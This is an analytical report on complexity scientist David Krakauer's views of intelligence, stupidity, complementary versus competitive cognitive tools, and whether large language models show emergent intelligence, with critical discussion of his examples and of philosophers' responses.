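# David Krakauer on artificial intelligence, cognitive artifacts and human intelligence

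## Krakauer's work and his definitions of intelligence, ignorance and stupidity

David Krakauer is an evolutionary theorist and the president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complex systems research in New Mexico. He studies how intelligence evolved, and since the mid-2010s he has also argued about how computers affect it. He defines intelligence as making hard problems easy, which is not how most psychologists use the word. He thinks large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, have plenty of capability but no intelligence. In his view, the more immediate danger from AI is that people will lose skill and judgment by relying on it.

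Krakauer earned degrees in biology and computer science before receiving a doctorate in evolutionary theory from Oxford in 1995, according to Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' *Professor David Krakauer*. He went to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1999, served on the Santa Fe Institute's faculty from 2002 to 2011, and then directed the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery in Madison. The Santa Fe Institute brought him back as president on 1 August 2015, after an 18-month search. The institute's profile page, *David Krakauer*, still lists him as president.

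Complexity science, the institute's field, studies systems with many parts that adapt to one another, such as brains, economies and ant colonies. Krakauer illustrated this in Nautilus' *Ingenious* (2015), a long magazine interview, by comparing the sun with the Ebola virus. The sun is vast, yet a few pages of formulas describe how it works, because nothing in it learns. The virus has only a few genes, yet he said that we know nothing about it. He was exaggerating, since virologists know a good deal, but his complaint was about the lack of a general theory. In a later podcast, StarTalk's *Emergence Explained with David Krakauer*, he borrowed a classification that the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed in 1948. At one end are the simple laws of classical physics, and at the other are disorderly systems such as gases, which averages describe very well. Organisms, brains and cities fall between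 them, in what Weaver called organized complexity, where good mathematics is scarce. Krakauer regards intelligence as the prototype of an adaptive system with many parts. This background helps to explain why he wants a definition of intelligence that would fit any species, and why he values short descriptions so highly.

### The definitions of 2015

In the Nautilus interview Krakauer separated five things that ordinary speech tends to run together:

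- Ignorance is a lack of data. However clever people are, they cannot solve a problem without the data it requires.
- Being wrong has something in common with ignorance, in that extra data make the right answer more likely.
- Stupidity is the use of a rule for which extra data do not improve the chance of being right, and may well reduce it.
- Intelligence is finding very simple solutions to complex problems.
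- Genius is making the problem go away.

He did not say exactly how being wrong differs from being ignorant. He probably meant that an ignorant person lacks an adequate basis for an answer, while someone who is wrong has settled on a false answer that more evidence would correct.

Krakauer draws his account of genius from the history of astronomy. Before Johannes Kepler, astronomers accommodated new observations by adding more circles to their models of the planets. Kepler replaced the circles with an ellipse. Isaac Newton then derived the ellipse from a law of gravity, and Albert Einstein replaced Newton's theory with a deeper one. Krakauer added that most people can see at once that an intelligent solution is an improvement, but a work of genius changes the representation of the problem so thoroughly that it looks slightly mad at first. This test causes some trouble for his later examples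 of stupidity.

### The Rubik's Cube

Krakauer's favourite illustration is the Rubik's Cube. The cube has eight corner pieces, which can be arranged in 8! orders. Each corner can point three ways, but the first seven determine the twist of the last. The twelve edge pieces can be arranged in 12! orders, and each can flip two ways, but the first eleven determine the last. Legal turns reach only half of the combined orders, so the total is 8! × 3⁷ × 12! × 2¹¹ ÷ 2, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. Krakauer used looser figures, a billion billion in 2015 and "on the order of 10 quintillion" a year later. He called these positions solutions, although only one of them is the solved cube.

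Someone who turns the faces of a Rubik's Cube at random will eventually solve it, but at one turn per second this takes an average of roughly 4.3 × 10¹⁹ seconds, or 1.4 trillion years, about a hundred times the age of the universe. Krakauer calls this ignorance. His example of stupidity is turning only one face, over and over. The cube returns to its starting position after four quarter turns, so this never solves it unless one of those four positions is the solved one. Intelligence is a set of rules that guarantees a solution from any starting position in some fixed number of steps. When Krakauer repeated the example to the podcast host Sam Harris in *Complexity & Stupidity* (2016), he spoke of solving any cube in 20 minutes or less. At one turn per second, that is at most 1,200 turns, compared with an average of about 43 quintillion for random turning.

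The example uses random performance as a baseline, which most definitions of intelligence lack. For Krakauer, intelligent behaviour does significantly better than chance, and stupid behaviour does significantly worse. He told Harris that stupidity also involves pursuing the hopeless rule "with alacrity and enthusiasm".

Asked in 2015 whether stupidity was the opposite of intelligence, Krakauer said no, but in his cube example it is, because the two lie on either side of chance on a single scale of time to solution. The cube also fits his definition of ignorance rather badly, since the random player can see every coloured sticker and lacks a method rather than data in the usual sense. The comparison with chance and the question about data are separate criteria, and Krakauer relies mainly on the one about data when he turns from puzzles to science.

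### What more data does to a bad rule

The following calculation, which is not Krakauer's own, illustrates how a rule can turn good effort into worse answers. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions by consulting several independent sources and following the majority, and each source is right 60% of the time. With three sources, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which comes to 64.8%. With five sources, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. The person's accuracy starts at 60% with one source and rises with every extra pair.

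If each source is right only 40% of the time, the same rule gives an accuracy of 40% with one source, 35.2% with three and 31.7% with five, so the person's diligence in consulting more sources now makes them less accurate. If each source is right half the time, accuracy stays at 50% however many the person consults. This matches the milder part of Krakauer's definition, where data fail to help.

Stupidity in this sense therefore depends on both a rule and the setting in which it is used, and is not a trait of a person. Majority voting, for example, is sensible in one setting but harmful in the other. The cure also differs from the cure for ignorance, because the sources already provide useful information that is lost under majority voting. With five bad sources, a person who did the opposite of what the majority recommended would be right 68.3% of the time.

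People would presumably discover such an error by checking past answers against the facts, and the results of that check are themselves data. Whether "more data" helps therefore depends on the kind of data. More of the same kind deepens the error, while another kind may expose it. Krakauer does not specify which kind he means in his definition, and his historical examples would be classified differently depending on the kind.

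### Wegener's critics and Lowell's canals

One of the two examples of stupidity in science that Krakauer gave Nautilus is geologists' rejection of continental drift. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents, whose outlines roughly fit together, had once formed a single land mass and then drifted apart. His colleagues rejected the idea on the ground that no mechanism could move continents. In the 1930s, as Krakauer tells it, Arthur Holmes supplied one, slow convection beneath the surface, but geologists still refused to accept drift. Krakauer says their ignorance had by then become stupidity, because they had both the pattern and the mechanism but were applying rules from before Wegener that no longer suited the evidence.

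It is not clear that this case satisfies his own definition of stupidity. Demanding a mechanism was reasonable, since the resemblance between coastlines was suggestive but could have been a coincidence, and moving a continent requires an enormous force. Holmes had shown how drift might happen, but not that it does. More importantly, geologists changed their minds after surveys of the ocean floor in the 1960s produced new evidence of spreading crust, and most accepted plate tectonics within a few years. By Krakauer's test, people who come to accept the truth when given more data were ignorant or wrong rather than stupid. They may have needed far more evidence than they should have, but that would make them slow to learn, which his definition does not cover.

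His remarks on genius weaken the case further. If a change in the rules normally looks crazy at first, we should expect competent people to resist it early on, just as they resist ideas that really are crazy. Krakauer offers no way to tell the two kinds of idea apart at the time.

The Martian canals are a much better example for Krakauer. In the nineteenth century, Giovanni Schiaparelli reported canals on the surface of Mars. Krakauer puts this down to ignorance, since Schiaparelli had seen markings and misdescribed them. Percival Lowell then declared that a Martian civilisation had built the canals for irrigation. In Krakauer's retelling, Lowell's justification was that the more he looked, the more canals he saw. Here more observation really did strengthen the mistake, because Lowell was adding sources of the 40% kind, all of them his own eye at a telescope. Krakauer also notes that the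 theory was absurdly elaborate for what it had to explain, so it fails his standard of simplicity too. Better pictures of Mars eventually disproved the canals. Lowell's faulty rule was his way of interpreting what he saw, so only data that did not depend on his interpretation could correct the error.

Both accounts are Krakauer's own brief summaries, and they illustrate his definition of stupidity. They do not show how common stupidity is in science, much less support his claim to Nautilus that it is the greatest problem facing the world.

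### IQ, athletes and other species

Krakauer has several objections to IQ, some stronger than others. The simplest is that a single number discards too much. He compared an IQ score to the price of a Picasso, from which someone who has not seen the painting can learn nothing about it. He also argues that an IQ test cannot measure the intelligence of an octopus, and that anyone who believes intelligence evolved should want a concept that applies across species. He still holds this view, and told Rutt in *EP 329 Worldviews* that evolution is integral to any conception of intelligence.

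These are fair complaints about IQ as a general theory of intelligence, but they leave open whether it measures something real in people. Krakauer went considerably further when Harris asked him about *g*, or general intelligence, the statistical factor that psychologists extract from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. He answered that the concept of IQ was "more or less" useless even for humans. He said it mainly measures working memory, which training can extend. He cited people who could at first repeat 10 or 11 digits, then learned ingenious ways of encoding them and reached as many as 300. He also cited Mozart, whose father had drilled him in music from a very early age.

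The digit experiments show only that a practised technique can greatly improve performance on one task. To undermine *g*, they would have to show that the practice also improved performance on the other tasks in the battery, and Krakauer gave no evidence of that. A test can also be a useful measure of an ability that responds to training, as tests of physical fitness are. When Harris suggested that people might differ innately before any training, Krakauer agreed and said that nobody yet knows by how much.

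He is more persuasive about athletes. He observes that we call mathematicians intelligent, painters talented and sportspeople skilled, and he thinks these distinctions are bogus. A skier or a tennis player makes something very difficult look effortless, which is what he means by intelligence. He suggested that the motor system may even be more intelligent than the frontal cortex, if intelligence is measured by the energy and resources that neurons need to solve a problem. He suspects that people don't call athletes intelligent partly because other animals also excel at movement, as birds do at flying, and people don't like to be outdone.

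"Hard" and "easy" depend on who is judging. Flight is hard for humans, but it is far from obvious that it was ever hard for a swallow. A pocket calculator also makes long division look easy, yet few people would call it intelligent. Krakauer needs a criterion beyond ease to exclude the calculator without also excluding the bird.

*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a 2021 talk in which Krakauer analysed how expert cubers work. A blindfolded solver has to memorise the state of the whole cube, while a sighted one can choose the next moves by looking at part of it. The sighted method needs more complicated rules, but practice can make them automatic, and sighted solvers make fewer errors. The competitive cubing community advances in steps, because each new technique takes individuals time to master. Krakauer generalised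 from cubing to define intelligence as acquiring representations and rules, often from other people, that make a problem tractable. Learning is therefore part of the definition, which fits his insistence to Harris that education makes people more intelligent and does not merely make them look it.

The account met with some disagreement at the workshop. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished intelligence from mere competence, which even insect larvae display without understanding what they are doing. Krakauer was more willing than the other speakers to call a system intelligent for competence in one narrow domain. In the later StarTalk interview he still defined intelligence as making a hard problem easy, but he now said that understanding and explanation are important to it and that people discuss them too little. This brings him closer to Dennett and considerably affects his verdict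 on machines.

These definitions are proposals about how to use certain words, not findings, and we can judge them by how well they sort the cases. The claims that Krakauer builds on them need separate support, and the kind of support varies. He uses historical cases and conceptual argument to defend his distinction between tools that leave the user with a skill and tools that do not. He relies on theoretical analysis for his view of language models, which he describes in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) as doing less with more. His warning about dependence, which in 2015 concerned apps that choose our books and restaurants, is a prediction about what happens to people, and experiments and field studies can test it.

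## Complementary and competitive tools: the argument from history and concepts

Krakauer's warning about dependence rests on a division of tools into two kinds, which he set out in a short Nautilus essay, *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016). He started from the idea of a cognitive artifact, a term the cognitive scientist Donald Norman introduced in the 1990s for devices that hold, display or process information for their users (Giardino, *Cognitive Artifacts*, 2025). Examples include maps, multiplication tables, shopping lists and computers.

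Krakauer's opening example is the astrolabe, an instrument for identifying stars and planets and following their motions. Geoffrey Chaucer wrote a manual on it in 1391. Krakauer says it aids memory, search and calculation, and he traces these three functions through the history of tools. Rhymes, lists and indexes help people remember. A chessboard helps them search, because it shows where the pieces are while the player works out possible sequences of moves. Tally sticks and abacuses help them calculate. He thinks phone apps merely repeat these functions. In his view, people have therefore had artificial intelligence of a sort since the Stone Age, and what matters about any new tool is its effect on its user.

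### The removal test

Krakauer calls a tool complementary if practised users can eventually do the task in their heads without it, and competitive if it raises performance only while people have it. He calls complementary tools teachers and coaches, and competitive ones serfs. One can tell them apart by taking the tool away and seeing how well the user does. An abacus expert can still calculate by imagining moving the beads, and someone who has studied a map can find the way from memory. People who rely on a calculator for long division, or on satellite navigation for directions, can do little of either task without them.

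He also says that experts can discard the slide rule, which is harder to believe. A slide rule multiplies two numbers by adding lengths proportional to their logarithms, and few people could picture a logarithmic scale well enough to read three digits off it. Regular users probably keep only a good sense of magnitude, a useful skill they develop because the rule gives just the digits of an answer and they have to place the decimal point themselves.

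In his conversation with Harris, Krakauer used a more ambitious example, the base-ten numerals that reached Europe from India by way of the Arab world. People who learn them can then multiply without paper. A notation can certainly change what people are able to do in their heads, as Krakauer says, but he exaggerated when he said that Roman numerals left Europeans unable to multiply or divide for much of their history. XII times IV, which he offered as a hopeless calculation, only requires writing XII four times and regrouping the symbols as XLVIII. For larger calculations, Romans and medieval Europeans used counting boards, similar to the abacus, and wrote down the results in Roman numerals.

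### "No better" and "worse"

In a conversation that Harris released in July 2016, Krakauer said that a person who loses a calculator is "probably worse" off than before they had it, because they have forgotten how to do long division. The essay, published two months later, made the weaker claim that without competitive tools we are "no better than when we started". The stronger claim is the one that has lasted. The show notes for The Generalist's *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), a podcast interview with Krakauer, describe AI as a competitive technology that atrophies our ability to think.

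Let B be how well a person does a task before using a tool, T how well they do it with the tool, and A how well they do it after losing the tool. Any useful tool makes T greater than B. With a complementary tool, A is also greater than B. With a competitive tool, A equals B if the person is left "no better" and is less than B if they are left "worse".

A child who gets a calculator before learning long division, and never learns it, ends up with A equal to B. She has lost no skill, though she missed the chance to learn one. An accountant who used to divide fluently but hasn't done so for twenty years has A below B. Researchers can check for "no better" by testing the same people before and after. To show that the tool made people worse, they also need a comparison group, because unpracticed skills fade even without a tool.

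Krakauer told Harris that he was not recommending taking people's phones away, and that we should worry about competitive tools if we can't depend on always having them. But we nearly always do have them, and his better argument is about side effects. He believes that learning the abacus also improves language and geometry, and that maps train a more general kind of spatial reasoning, so someone who gives up maps loses more than the ability to cross a city. He cited the wooden cubes that Einstein and Frank Lloyd Wright played with as children. Both men credited the cubes with some of their later intuitions. Two men's recollections are weak evidence, and only experiments can settle whether such skills transfer.

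### Exbodiment

Krakauer uses the term exbodiment to explain how people internalize tools. They outsource thought to made objects, which in turn retrain the mind. In *Exbodiment*, Krakauer (2024) pictures this as a helix, in which better minds design better objects and better objects let people become more skilled. In chess, one of his examples, players first learn on a physical board. With enough practice, they can play blindfold, keeping the whole position in memory. Further play on real boards sharpens the imagined one, so that they see strategically important arrangements in finer detail.

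Chess illustrates only half of the loop. Players improve by using the board, but they have not improved the board itself, which has had the same 64 squares for centuries. The Japanese abacus would be a more complete example, since its makers gradually removed beads that users didn't need for calculation.

Krakauer also thinks that an object can help by being difficult to use. Chopin wrote his Preludes on a poor, locally built piano in Majorca, and Keith Jarrett improvised his Köln concert on an inferior instrument after a mix-up over the rental. Krakauer argues that the piano's limitations pushed each musician towards something new, although nobody knows what either man would have played on a better one. He also cites a study in which people practised using chopsticks with their weaker hand for six weeks. Their brain activity moved from the prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with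 deliberate planning, to the premotor cortex, which they associate with practised movement. This supports his claim that practice changes how the brain handles a tool, but it does not distinguish complementary tools from competitive ones, since practice at typing on a calculator might well have the same effect.

### Measuring what a physical puzzle contributes

*Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow, 2025) gives a more formal treatment, using the Soma Cube, a puzzle whose seven pieces fit together into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. The puzzle has 240 solutions, not counting rotations and reflections. It can also be written as a logic problem, with a variable for each possible placement of a piece and more than 150,000 clauses stating, for instance, that two pieces cannot occupy the same cell. People can solve the wooden version but could not solve the logical one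 by direct reasoning.

They measured difficulty by the branching factor, which is the number of moves available from a given position. By sampling positions, they estimated an average of 29.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.84 to 30.72. The number falls as the cube fills up. To compare strategies they used the effective branching factor, b, which they obtained from the total number of positions, N, that a search generates:

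1 + b + b² + b³ + b⁴ + b⁵ + b⁶ = N

In other words, b is the number of branches each step would have in a perfectly regular tree of the same size. A small change in b can greatly change the size of the search. In an invented example, b = 3 gives 1,093 positions and b = 2 gives 127, so removing one branch in three makes the search almost nine times smaller.

Their baseline was a program that puts pieces anywhere they fit and backs up when it gets stuck. They then added strategies that imitate what the physical object makes easy:

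- Filling neighbouring cells in a fixed order, or completing the bottom layer first, as gravity encourages people to do on a table.
- Abandoning any position with an isolated hole of one or two cells, because every piece has at least three.
- Filling the cell with the fewest legal placements next.
- Storing "landmarks", which are partial assemblies that lead to many solutions, along with known dead ends, and jumping straight to the landmarks.

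Landmarks reduced the effective branching factor most. Discarding positions with impossible holes also made a large difference. This measure doesn't include the time the program needs to find and store the landmarks first, which grows with the number it stores. Kardeş and colleagues compare this to chunking, the way experts learn to see several pieces as one unit.

The work gives some precision to Krakauer's idea that intelligence makes hard problems easy, and it shows how a physical object can help do this. However, it used programs rather than human solvers, and its links to human thought are analogies with earlier research. The measure also does not distinguish complementary tools from competitive ones. A person who has learned the landmarks and a person who reads them off a screen face equally small searches, but only the first could manage without the screen.

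### Danaher's reconstruction

Krakauer never laid out his case against competitive tools as a formal argument. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, did it for him in September 2016, in an essay for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies:

1. Making and using complementary artifacts is good for us, while making and using competitive ones is bad, or at least could be.
2. People keep adding to the stock of competitive artifacts.
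3. So the world that people are building will harm them, or at least could.

Danaher concedes that this is vague, but says it has to be because Krakauer's essay is vague. If the claim is that competitive tools are always bad, Krakauer himself has given a counterexample. He told Harris that the car is a competitive artifact that leaves us unfit and kills a great many people, but that we have accepted it because it is so useful. If the claim is only that competitive tools could be bad, the conclusion follows, but hardly anyone would deny it. Danaher assumes that the harm begins when dependence passes some threshold. The argument then needs a premise about where that threshold lies, which Krakauer does not provide.

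The favourable half of the first premise is also doubtful. Krakauer told Harris that a hateful or intolerant culture leaves an imprint on how people reason, just as the abacus does. Such a culture would easily pass the removal test, so passing it cannot be enough to make something good for us.

Danaher first objects to the categories themselves. He suspects that tools lie on a spectrum, and he thinks that Krakauer's complementary tools are like training wheels, which the learner eventually discards. But Danaher never outgrows his pen and notepad. He thinks much better with them than without them, and he does not feel that they replace him. Krakauer's scheme has no good place for them, although most writers and mathematicians would rank them among the most helpful tools for thinking.

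His main objection is that tools change the whole set of mental tasks people face, which he calls their cognitive ecology. Someone with a to-do list no longer searches their memory for the items, but has to write the list, keep it and remember to look at it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will make people forgetful. Writing did change what people needed to remember, but it also let them do much that they could not do before. In a reply to Krakauer that Danaher quotes, the novelist R. Scott Bakker concluded that the distinction has "no reliable evaluative force", because nobody can yet know what trade-offs AI will bring.

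Danaher accepts this as a reply to a blanket argument but gives three reasons why it doesn't settle the matter. It doesn't rule out narrower arguments, such as the philosopher Evan Selinger's point that an affectionate message loses some of its value if a machine composes it. A good outcome with writing doesn't guarantee one with AI. And uncertainty is no reason to rush ahead. He is right, particularly about history. Writing took over some of the work of memory and left people plenty of other thinking to do, whereas machines that outdid people at every mental task might leave them none.

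### Does the label belong to the tool or to its use?

Other philosophers have sorted cognitive artifacts differently. Heersmink (2013), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Artifacts*, classified them by how they carry information. A map resembles the place it represents, a thermometer responds directly to temperature, and a written number has its meaning by convention. Fasoli (2017), in *Substitutive, Complementary and Constitutive Cognitive Artifacts*, objected that this groups paper maps with satellite navigation, although they demand very different things of the user. A map reader has to match the map to the surroundings and choose a route, while a driver with satellite navigation only has to enter an address and tell left from right. Fasoli therefore calls the map complementary and the navigation device substitutive. He adds a constitutive class for artifacts without which a task could not exist,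 such as texts for reading.

Fasoli uses the word "complementary" for what happens while a tool is in use, and Krakauer uses it for what remains afterwards. A tool can be complementary in Fasoli's sense but not in Krakauer's. For example, a walker who consults a map at every corner does mental work each time, but may remember almost nothing of the route. Heersmink (2021), in *Varieties of Artifacts*, comes closer to Krakauer by distinguishing temporary supports that people use to learn a skill, such as the abacus, from permanent ones, such as digital calendars.

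Fasoli also describes a traveller who memorises a route from a map, sets out, and checks a navigation device once or twice to make sure. The device complements this traveller's sense of direction. Fasoli still classifies it as substitutive, because its purpose is to get people to their destination, and says the traveller uses only part of its function. He thinks most people will use all of it, since they generally avoid mental effort. He imagines navigation devices that sometimes switch off their instructions and show only a map.

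Whether a person keeps a skill depends on how they use the tool, and the design of the tool makes some uses much more likely than others. Krakauer's examples don't show this because he compares expert users of the abacus with ordinary users of the calculator. A shopkeeper who has never done a sum without touching the beads would fail his test, and a pupil who estimates each answer before checking it on a calculator might pass.

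### The chess engine as a coach

Chess engines ought to be the clearest competitive artifacts. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) ran a version of Stockfish on a mid-1990s desktop processor and estimated its strength at 3300 Elo, the standard chess rating. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, was rated just under 2800. A lead of 400 points already corresponds to an expected score of 90%, so a modern engine is far stronger than any human even on a thirty-year-old machine.

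In 2016 Krakauer classed AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, as a competitive tool. He told Harris that it was opaque even to its designers and that it replaces our ability to reason about the game. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), he and his colleague Christopher Kempes wrote that chess engines "have become coaches rather than replacements". Grandmasters study with them but still choose their own moves in tournaments. The two remarks concern different games, but the programs are similar enough that the change needs explaining. The remarks don't conflict if "competitive" describes how people use a program, but it is hard to see how both can be right if it describes the program itself.

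Chess is unusual in that its rules enforce the removal test, since players may train with an engine but can't use one during a game. There is some evidence that they do well without it. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* describes a study by Strittmatter and colleagues of 125 years of professional tournaments. The share of moves that match Stockfish's choice has risen steadily, and it rises faster among players born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn with strong engines. This fits the idea of the engine as a coach, but those players also had online opponents and large databases of games. The measure may also overstate their skill, because people who study with engines will tend to pick the moves that engines prefer. Kempes and Krakauer point to the growing number of people who play chess, which shows that the game has survived but is weak evidence of anyone's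 skill.

A player who trains with Stockfish chooses a move, sees the engine's evaluation and gradually acquires better judgment, but does not learn to reproduce the engine mentally, as an abacus expert does with an abacus. In the earlier notation, A is above B but far below T. The engine therefore passes Krakauer's test, which compares people with their former selves, but fails Danaher's stricter version, which requires users to do about as well without the tool as with it. Stockfish also shows that a machine can be useful to learners despite being opaque, which is Krakauer's complaint about AlphaGo. A cheat who receives the engine's moves through a hidden earpiece learns much less, if anything.

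A language model can be a complementary or a competitive tool, depending on how it is used. A student who writes a draft, asks the model where the argument is weak and then fixes it alone is using the model much as a grandmaster uses a chess engine. If the student instead asks for the finished essay, the model is a ghostwriter, and the student will probably be no better at writing essays afterwards. An experienced author who uses a ghostwriter has more skill to lose if the ghostwriting replaces practice.

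The comparison with chess is only partly encouraging. An engine's evaluation of a move is far more reliable than a language model's evaluation of an argument, and a chess player soon finds out who won. More importantly, few offices require people to work without the model, as chess tournaments require players to compete without engines, and someone who needs a report by Friday usually wants the report more than the ability to write it. The same model can teach a student to write an essay or write it for them, so a tired student can switch from the first use to the second with a single request.

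A tool can also be taken away halfway through a task. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg warns in KQED's *The Problem with Having a Superhuman Teammate (with Jon Kleinberg)* that a brilliant AI collaborator may make decisions its human partners don't understand, or leave them with work they can't finish. A chess player who took over an engine's game at move 30 might have a winning position but be unable to win without understanding why it was winning.

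## Theoretical analysis: why he calls language models capable but not intelligent

Krakauer made his fullest argument about language models in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, a theoretical paper of September 2025 written with the neuroscientist John Krakauer and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. They asked what "emergence" means in the study of complex systems and whether published findings about language models meet that standard. They concluded that some networks may have emergent capabilities, although the evidence is incomplete, but that nobody has yet shown emergent intelligence in a language model.

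### Emergence as a shorter description

AI researchers usually call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models grow, or if nobody trained the model to have it. Krakauer and his co-authors reserve the word for a reorganization, whether sudden or gradual, that allows a new, shorter description of a system that still predicts what the system will do. Such a description comes from coarse-graining, or replacing the details with a few summary variables. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without tracking the molecules.

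Many coarse descriptions don't work. In *David Krakauer reflects on the foundations and future of complexity science*, Krakauer gave Middlebrooks (2025) an example of one that does and one that doesn't. Doctors can detect sickle-cell disease from the letters of a DNA sequence because each letter reliably stands in for some complicated chemistry. He thinks game theory's division of people into cooperators and defectors failed as a guide to real behaviour because the labels match no stable state of mind.

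The 2025 paper lists five conditions and requires at least some of them:

- Scaling: adding more of the same parts produces a new organization with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state has its own description.
- Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to do better.
- Novel bases: the system finds a small internal "alphabet" with which to encode regularities.
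- Generalization: abilities that arise from one task help with different ones.

Krakauer and his co-authors also distinguish two sources of complexity. They use "knowledge-out" emergence for cases like a quartz crystal, which produces a voltage under pressure although its atoms are simple and nobody designed them to do this. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structured information from complicated surroundings and adjust each part individually. An impressive performance by a knowledge-in system is weak evidence of emergence, because training may have built it in. They therefore want to see both the local mechanism and the global result. In a flock, for example, each bird matches its neighbours' direction and stays close to them without crowding them, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles.

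This demand is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on how well researchers can examine a model's inner workings, so "unproven" may partly mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

### Three-digit addition

The best-known evidence for sudden abilities includes a test of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 1% of the sums right. One with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues later showed that some such jumps disappear when the scoring gives partial credit.

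To illustrate with a calculation made for this report, suppose every answer has four digits, all four must be right, and the model gets each digit right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Its score is then p⁴. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% therefore correspond to accuracies per digit of about 32%, 53% and 95%, a much more gradual rise. The third model is also more than thirteen times the size of the second, while the second is only about twice the size of the first, so much of the suddenness comes from the lack of models in between. Other researchers doubt that changing the measure removes every jump.

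Krakauer and his co-authors don't need to settle this dispute, because a sudden improvement isn't necessarily emergent. For example, a program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last loop. They also object to comparing the enlargement of a model to freezing water, because water freezes when only the temperature is lowered, whereas enlarging a model changes a vast number of interdependent parameters and often the training text as well.

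They want evidence of a change inside the network. There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. A network could memorize most of their sums, or it could learn the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Either network might score 80% on three-digit addition, but only the second has found a shorter description, and it would probably do much better on longer numbers.

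Krakauer and his co-authors are more impressed by work in progress by Guth and Ménard on a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. As some networks grow, their error on new data falls, rises and then falls again. That curve alone is weak evidence of emergence, since ordinary regression can produce it too. But Guth and Ménard found that the statistical structure of the network's weights also changed in kind at the peak of the curve. Krakauer and his co-authors accept this as an emergent capability.

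### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flipping any opposing discs they trap. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on lists of legal moves, and then found a representation of the board inside it. The board is a true coarse-graining of the game because many different sequences of moves lead to the same position, and a player who knows the position and whose turn it is can work out every legal move without knowing the earlier ones.

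The network did not need to grow for this to happen, so the example concerns compression, not scaling. Krakauer and his co-authors still have two doubts. First, another group of researchers concluded that the internal model was a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less compact than a board. Their second doubt is whether the network uses its board to choose moves, for which they see only weak evidence. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the board, a few lines earlier, as "causally relevant". The network's makers had edited the internal board and seen the predicted moves change to suit the edited position, which is fairly direct evidence of use. The first doubt is more serious for Krakauer, because his whole case is about economy.

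### Calculators and mathematicians

The paper also separates capability from intelligence, and its introduction uses a pocket calculator as an example. A calculator contains several efficient methods for computing functions, but it can't draw an analogy between them or adapt one into something new. Physicists do this constantly. For example, they used the inverse square law, by which a force or intensity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, for gravity, electric charge and sound. This ability to reuse ideas gives Krakauer a criterion for intelligence other than ease, which his 2015 definition lacked.

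Krakauer and his co-authors say that a gifted mathematician does "more with less", using a modest set of ideas to explain an increasing number of things. The alternative is "more with more", which needs an ever larger set. This description is more favorable to machines than the podcast's "less with more", because it implies that they achieve a great deal. Krakauer and his co-authors expect many of the machines' abilities to exceed human ones, as calculators have in arithmetic for over a century. They also allow that a great many problems may be solvable only by brute force, and that language models will be extraordinarily useful for these.

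Their evidence that models lack economy is indirect. They cite the models' high energy use and Anthropic's finding that the mechanisms behind even simple responses are massively complex. They also describe a study in which monkeys and humans learned associations between symbols, with the right associations depending on a hidden context. Both species could learn the context by laborious trial and error, and a similar pattern of activity then formed in the hippocampus. Humans could also form this pattern within minutes after someone explained the task in words. Krakauer and his co-authors say that nobody has demonstrated this kind of change in a language model.

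They have no theory of which tasks a model will master by getting larger and which need a new internal organization. They also can't say how much of the world language already describes, although the more it describes, the less a model has to infer. They mention some evidence in the models' favour, such as that networks trained on language can extend the behaviour of numerical systems without further training. The paper's position is therefore that the models' intelligence is unproven and that there is little reason to expect it, which is weaker than the flat denials in the publicity for Krakauer's podcasts.

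### Libraries, theories and constraint

Krakauer was less definite in 2023. When he was asked in Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* whether GPT-4 understands us, he answered "yes and no", because researchers did not agree on what understanding is. The same year, on The Jim Rutt Show, he borrowed the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries. He said they contain established knowledge and provide a background for discovery, but do not make discoveries. He argued that people make breakthroughs by departing from common thinking, which a model trained on everyone's writing reflects. Rutt replied that models would make terrible libraries because they invent facts, and that they are better as quick analysts.

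In the same conversation Krakauer said that training a network creates a theory of whatever it learns about. He used "theory" broadly enough to include a bacterium that follows sugar. This is still a much more generous view than the library comparison, because a theory has consequences that nobody has written down and that a library therefore can't contain.

He also described how scientists might extract a short theory from a large network. They train the network on data, remove the connections it doesn't need, and then search for an algebraic formula that reproduces the remaining network's output. Miles Cranmer and colleagues had found a short new formula in cosmology this way. Krakauer wanted to keep the full network for prediction and use the formula for understanding.

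Krakauer thinks understanding needs constraint. If a time traveller had given Tycho Brahe a powerful computer, he argued, Brahe would never have hired Kepler to do his calculations. Kepler would not have found his laws, and Newton would not have simplified them further. Calculus was a way for people with small memories to cope with complicated data. Krakauer suggested hobbling the next models until they become smart. He compared two examinations, one in a library with Google and one in a dark cave with a pencil, and said only the second would reveal a person's ability.

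An examiner would learn more about the candidate from the cave, but the candidate wouldn't necessarily discover more there. The history is also one-sided. Kepler gave up circular orbits for Mars because his best circular model missed Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. With less accurate data, he would have kept the circles. He needed Brahe's precision as well as his own preference for a simple curve.

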